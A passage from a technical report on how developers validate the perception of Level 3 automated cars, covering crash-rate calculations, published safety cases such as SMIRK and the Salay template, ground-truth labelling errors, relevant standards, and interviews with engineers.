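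Sales figures alone can't show how much these systems have driven, because an owner may rarely meet the traffic jams in which they work. Suppose each of Honda's 100 cars spent 100 hours a year in automated traffic-jam driving. If the fleet had no crashes in three years, or 30,000 hours, the rule of three would support a rate of at most one crash in 10,000 hours. If 10,000 cars each spent 50 hours in this mode over one year without a crash, the limit would be about one in 167,000 hours. An absence of known crashes is weak evidence of a low crash rate unless the manufacturer also publishes the hours of use. It also can't show how often the cars failed to detect an object but didn't hit it.

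BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis have since pulled back from Level 3. They mainly cited low customer interest and the high cost of the technology. Stellantis shelved its system before selling it. These decisions don't show whether the systems were safe.

Cost and safety are nevertheless connected. A Level 3 car needs backup steering and braking systems as well as sensors, yet customers could use the early Level 3 systems only in slow traffic. The companies may have found the perception needed for a faster, more useful system too expensive, even if they never described this as a safety problem.

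General Motors and some Chinese carmakers are still going ahead. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for use on specified roads. A Changan car may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand may do so at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. These limits narrow the operational domain, which makes relevant evidence easier to collect, but only about driving at those speeds.

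## Safety cases, standards and interviews with engineers: what validation has to contain

Before a carmaker tells drivers that they may look away from the road, it has to combine its test results, simulations and calculations into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for perception has to connect the errors that a network makes on individual images to the number of crashes that people will tolerate. Engineers have published methods for doing this, but these methods rely on assumptions that are hard to test.

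### From a crash rate to a test

In the earlier example of a Level 3 car approaching a broken-down truck at 130 km/h, the developer would have to complete seven steps. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The developer chooses a tolerable crash rate, such as the one crash into a stopped vehicle per 100 million miles used earlier.
2. The crash rate becomes a limit on perception errors. As calculated earlier, a car that meets a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 miles may then detect at most one in 10,000 of them too late, if every late detection ends in a crash. The truck is too close for a ten-second takeover request, so the driver can't be part of the calculation.
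3. The limit becomes a set of requirements for particular objects, distances and conditions. On a dry road, the truck has to be in the local model, in the correct lane, at least 127 metres ahead. If a wet road allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 181 metres, or the car has to slow to about 108 km/h.
4. The developer collects data that cover the ODD. The 30,000 detections without a failure that this limit requires have to come from different stopped vehicles. If the limit has to hold separately in daylight, at dusk and in rain, it needs 30,000 for each.
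5. Testers compare the network's output with ground truth.
6. The developer decides how much a runtime monitor contributes. If a monitor caught half of the errors early enough for the car to brake, the network could make twice as many. The monitors described earlier don't achieve this at a tolerable false alarm rate.
7. After release, the developer checks whether the limit holds in traffic. If 100,000 cars each drive 200 hours a year at an average of 60 mph, they will meet about 120,000 stopped vehicles, and the limit allows 12 late detections.

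In step 7, the fleet encounters 30,000 stopped vehicles in three months. The developer needed that many before release but probably couldn't find them. Monitoring the fleet is therefore very informative, but customers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

For step 3, *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts a method from the chemical industry, in which engineers use prompt words to think of ways a system could go wrong. In the truck example, "omission" suggests a truck missing from the local model, "commission" a truck in the model that doesn't exist, and "incorrect" a real truck placed in the wrong lane. Each type of error needs its own limit, because otherwise a developer could eliminate misses by making the car brake for every faint echo.

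For step 4, Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording real roads under varied conditions. These recordings also contain details that nobody thought to specify, which a test track or synthetic images may lack.

The evidence is weakest where error rates per image are used to estimate how often a car will detect a stopped vehicle too late. Suppose the network can first detect a stopped truck at 200 metres, which leaves 40 frames before the car is 127 metres away, and the tracker accepts the truck after any five detections. If misses were independent, a network that missed the truck in 60 percent of frames would still be too late for only about one truck in 35,000. But if the network misses some trucks in every frame and always detects the others, it has to miss no more than 0.01 percent of frames to keep late detections to one truck in 10,000. The permissible error rate per image therefore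 differs by a factor of 6,000, depending on how misses cluster. To find out how they cluster, developers need to test the network on many different stopped vehicles, not on many images of the same few.

### A stopped car in Karlsruhe

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a template for calculating a crash rate from errors in individual frames. For each dangerous situation, they multiply three quantities:

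crash rate = how often the situation occurs × probability of a dangerous series of errors in it × probability that such a series ends in a crash.

They add up the results for all the situations on their list and include an allowance for unlisted ones. They suggest basing that allowance on the 0.6 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US classification does not cover. However, the classification describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

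Their worked example is a stopped car ahead. The perception component is a lidar detector called PointPillars, and the ODD is undemanding, with clear summer days in a city like Karlsruhe and a top speed of 40 km/h. The calculation runs as follows:

- As in the stopped-car scenario described earlier, a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.
- In test recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and in 4.5 percent of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues use upper limits of 6.7 and 11.0 percent.
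- If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in 55 frames is then at most about one in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and one in 485 in crowded scenes.
- Weighted by how often each type of scene occurs, this gives one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres, so the upper limit is one crash per 5,000 kilometres.

That is about 170 times the earlier human benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The result is a cautious upper limit, not an estimate of how often the car would crash, but it is far too high to justify releasing the car.

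The calculation also shows that more evidence would help most in crowded scenes. They account for 89 percent of the upper limit because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. If more recordings brought their upper limit down to that of ordinary scenes, the result would improve to one crash per 43,000 kilometres without any change to the detector.

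However, more frames wouldn't fix the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector always misses, the crash probability would rise from one in 10,000 approaches to about one in 900. Such cars would appear in only one or two of the 1,546 test frames, so the measured miss rate would barely change.

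An advantage of the template is that developers can reuse most of it when they retrain the network. They have to measure the frame error rates again, but can keep the list of dangerous situations and the estimates of how often these occur.

### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component of SMIRK, a Swedish research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar detects an object on a collision course, and a camera network decides whether it is a pedestrian. A monitor called the safety cage then blocks braking if the image differs too much from the training data.

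The team followed AMLAS, a six-stage method for arguing that a learned component is safe. The method calls for 34 documents and other work products. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. These showed three figures that were not in the training data (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), as well as cubes and pyramids.

| Measure | Limit used in the test | Network alone | With safety cage |
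|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly detected pedestrian, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network met the limit on false detections only with the safety cage, but the cage also rejected real people. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, and the construction worker accounted for 92 percent of the increase. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. Road workers are especially likely to be on the carriageway, so this would be a serious weakness in a real system. A safer design might brake for an unfamiliar object instead of ignoring it, though this would cause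 more false alarms.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in 25 variations of them. It avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Braking in all 50 runs supports the claim that the rate of failure to brake is at most about 6 percent, but only if the runs are independent.

The team concluded that the component met all its requirements, but the test for one of them used a looser limit than the requirement itself. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-frame sequences, while the test allowed 3 percent. The result of 2.3 percent passes the test but fails the requirement. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the team published both the requirement and the test.

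Also, no calculation connects the limits to a tolerable crash rate. The team took the 93 percent limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted others from earlier research, then checked in simulation that they were workable. Salay and colleagues' template includes such a calculation, but their example has far less test data. A developer would need both the calculation and the larger body of test data.

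SMIRK's risk assessment would also have to change for a Level 3 car. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. A Level 3 driver may be watching a film, so the same miss would be much harder to control.

### When the ground truth is wrong

SMIRK's simulator records the exact position of every pedestrian, but on a real road engineers have to create that record themselves. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, from RWTH Aachen University, divides a perception test into three parts. The test criteria define what the system must achieve and how to measure it, the scenarios set the conditions, and the reference data provide the correct answer. The review concludes that none of the three yet has a sufficient solution, and that they depend on one another. For example, a criterion that applies at 127 metres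 needs reference data that are reliable at that distance.

Each source of reference data has its own weaknesses. A more accurate lidar on the test car can measure distances well, but spray or a vehicle in front may block both its view and that of the sensors under test. Satellite positioning can locate a target vehicle precisely, but only if the testers have fitted that vehicle with a receiver. A 50-millisecond difference between the clocks of the reference and tested systems makes a stopped truck appear 1.8 metres out of place to a car travelling at 130 km/h.

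People can label recordings from any road, but they overlook distant objects and make other mistakes. Suppose the limit is one missed vehicle in 10,000, and the labelers overlook one in 1,000. If the network misses the same vehicles, its true miss rate is ten times the limit, but the test records no misses. If instead one label in 1,000 marks a vehicle that isn't there, even a perfect network appears to miss vehicles at ten times the limit.

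Testers can review every case in which the label and the network disagree. This removes many false labels but, like the comparison of redundant channels described earlier, it doesn't find shared errors. To estimate how common those are, testers again have to check a large sample of scenes in which the label and the network agree, using a different sensor or later frames.

Even exact ground truth requires a rule for what counts as a correct detection. SMIRK's testers drew a box around the true pedestrian and compared it with the network's box. They counted the detection as correct if the boxes' overlap was at least half of the total area they covered. In one image, a single pixel of the pedestrian below a visible arm probably made the true box much larger. The ratio for the network's box around the visible part was only 0.3, so a detection good enough to trigger the brakes counted as false.

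### KI Absicherung

From 2019 to 2022, the German project KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") tried to establish a common method for such safety cases. It had a budget of €41 million and 24 partners, including Volkswagen, BMW, Bosch and Continental, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022). Its vision was to make the safety of AI components "provable", according to Schwalbe's slides for Continental, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023).

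The main result Fraunhofer IAIS reports is an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence. This could help companies and regulators compare safety cases, but it doesn't show that any particular network is safe. Schwalbe describes the use case as detecting pedestrians in single camera or lidar frames. Single-frame tests can't measure how long a dropout lasts.

The evidence in a safety case for a learned component can be of four kinds:

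- measured failure rates
- tests for known weaknesses, such as brittleness
- evidence that measures taken during development worked, such as better training data
- evidence that protections work while the car is driving

In the earlier formula for silent failures, λ comes from measured failure rates and *d* comes from tests of the runtime protections. The other two kinds of evidence can make those numbers more believable, but they don't replace them. A careful training process, for example, is a reason to expect fewer failures, but it rarely shows how many fewer.

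### What the standards require

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. The rating determines which development methods engineers should use, but the standard sets no permitted failure rate for software. Later standards deal more directly with perception errors that occur without a fault.

| Document | Requirements relevant to perception | What the developer still has to decide |
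|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | a measurable safety target for each hazard, tests of known triggering conditions, an acceptable risk from unknown scenarios, and monitoring after release | the target and the tests that would demonstrate it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | a structured safety argument for AI in road vehicles throughout its life | the evidence that suits the particular component |
| UL 4600 | a safety case with evidence for listed claims, including rates of misses and ghosts | how low those rates must be |
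| UN Regulation 157 | a minimum field of view, detection of conditions that reduce it, and track tests | how to show that perception rarely fails within that field |

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous products. This report takes the details of the standard's perception requirements from the RWTH Aachen review, which examined a draft of UL 4600 and an early version of Regulation 157.

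ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving as a whole. Its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804, says that a car should be demonstrably safer than an average human driver and free of unreasonable risk. The first condition can be expressed as a number once someone has chosen the right group of human drivers for comparison. The second depends partly on judgment, because a car could be safer than the average driver overall and still repeatedly hit a kind of vehicle that people would easily avoid.

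Regulation 157 contains the most specific numbers, including the maximum speed, the ten-second takeover period and the braking limits. An independent testing body checks the sensors' field of view with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near its edges. It chooses the details of each test, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one particular run. But the field-of-view requirement specifies how far the sensors must reach without limiting how often the software may miss something within that range.

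The truck example showed that the same error rate per image can be safe or dangerous depending on the tracker and on how misses cluster, which is a good reason not to prescribe one rate for every car. That argument doesn't apply to the car as a whole, so a regulator could require each manufacturer to state how many stopped vehicles its car may detect too late, and to submit the evidence for that figure.

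Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that international regulation requires a safety argument for the approval of automated vehicles. They add that standards are changing quickly and are "far from flawless", so a manufacturer can't make its case just by collecting the documents each standard requires.

### How engineers specify accuracy

Researchers have interviewed engineers about how they set requirements for perception. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) is based on group interviews with 19 experts from five companies. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) draws on further group interviews and a workshop in the Swedish car industry. Both papers cover how requirements for a driving function relate to requirements for data and labels, the connection between steps 3 and 4 of the truck example.

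The most recent study, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, April 2026), reports interviews with 13 practitioners, including engineers at Volvo, Scania and Aptiv, and three academic researchers. Saeeda and Abraham conclude that when a team adds a new ability or retrains a network, the written accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty often still apply to the old version. They call this backlog "requirements debt" because someone has to deal with it later at greater cost.

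The engineers described different ways of judging accuracy. A solution architect at Volvo said that engineers calculate accuracy for each scenario and then "take the worst scenario". A machine learning engineer at Cruise said that a decline in one area must be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important".

These two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an update raises the detection rate for stopped trucks from 99.9 to 99.99 percent in daylight but lowers it from 99 to 98 percent at dusk. Under the worst-scenario rule, the update makes the system worse. If 95 percent of encounters happen in daylight and the rest at dusk, the average rises from 99.855 to 99.8905 percent, so a developer could justify the update as an overall improvement. A safety case can accept the lower rate at dusk in exchange for the higher average, but only if the developer knows how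 often each condition occurs and the result at dusk still meets its own limit.

Neither engineer gave a required accuracy. The study was about how requirements change, so their companies may still have numerical targets, but it suggests that such targets can become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham also found that sensor upgrades and new risk assessment methods can invalidate earlier evidence. One engineer said that a new method gives different risk scores, so the tests have to change too.

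With 16 participants, mostly working in Sweden, the study can't establish how common these problems are. It is still useful evidence about how they arise, because the participants work on different parts of the process, from labeling data to testing finished vehicles.

### Does a safety case show safety or only effort?

A skeptic could say that a safety case mostly documents how hard the developer worked. The developer, who wants to sell the car, writes the case and selects the evidence. SMIRK's case contains every item that AMLAS prescribes, yet no calculation links its limit on missed pedestrians to a number of injuries. A company could likewise hold reviews, balance its datasets and train its staff without finding out how often its cars miss a stopped truck.

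The order of work can make this worse. Loba and colleagues cite a warning that engineers who gather evidence before formulating the argument tend to build the argument around that evidence, and that this bias has contributed to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere. Loba and colleagues found that carmakers commonly leave the argument until the end of development.

They recommend starting the argument with the first design and revising it as the car develops. For the motorway car, the early version would contain the claim that the car detects all but one in 10,000 stopped vehicles in time, with no evidence yet to support it. The developer would then know years before release that this evidence was missing, while it could still lower the maximum speed, add an independent emergency brake or start collecting recordings of stopped vehicles.

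The published cases support this defense to some extent. Salay and colleagues' calculation shows that crowded scenes need more data, and SMIRK's documents show a mismatch between a requirement and its test. Both problems are visible because engineers wrote down specific numbers. But these cases are published research that anyone can read. If a carmaker keeps its safety case confidential, only its own staff and the approval authority can look for such problems. Even a company that finds a gap may, under commercial pressure, accept a weak argument instead of delaying a car.

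Revising the safety case in service protects better if the developer decides in advance what result would count against it. Suppose the fleet records every stopped vehicle it encounters, and software later checks when each one entered the local model. If the car only just meets the limit of one late detection in 10,000, the developer should expect about three in 30,000 encounters, and seven or more would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The developer could commit to lowering the maximum speed or switching the system off if there were seven late detections, even if none had caused a crash.
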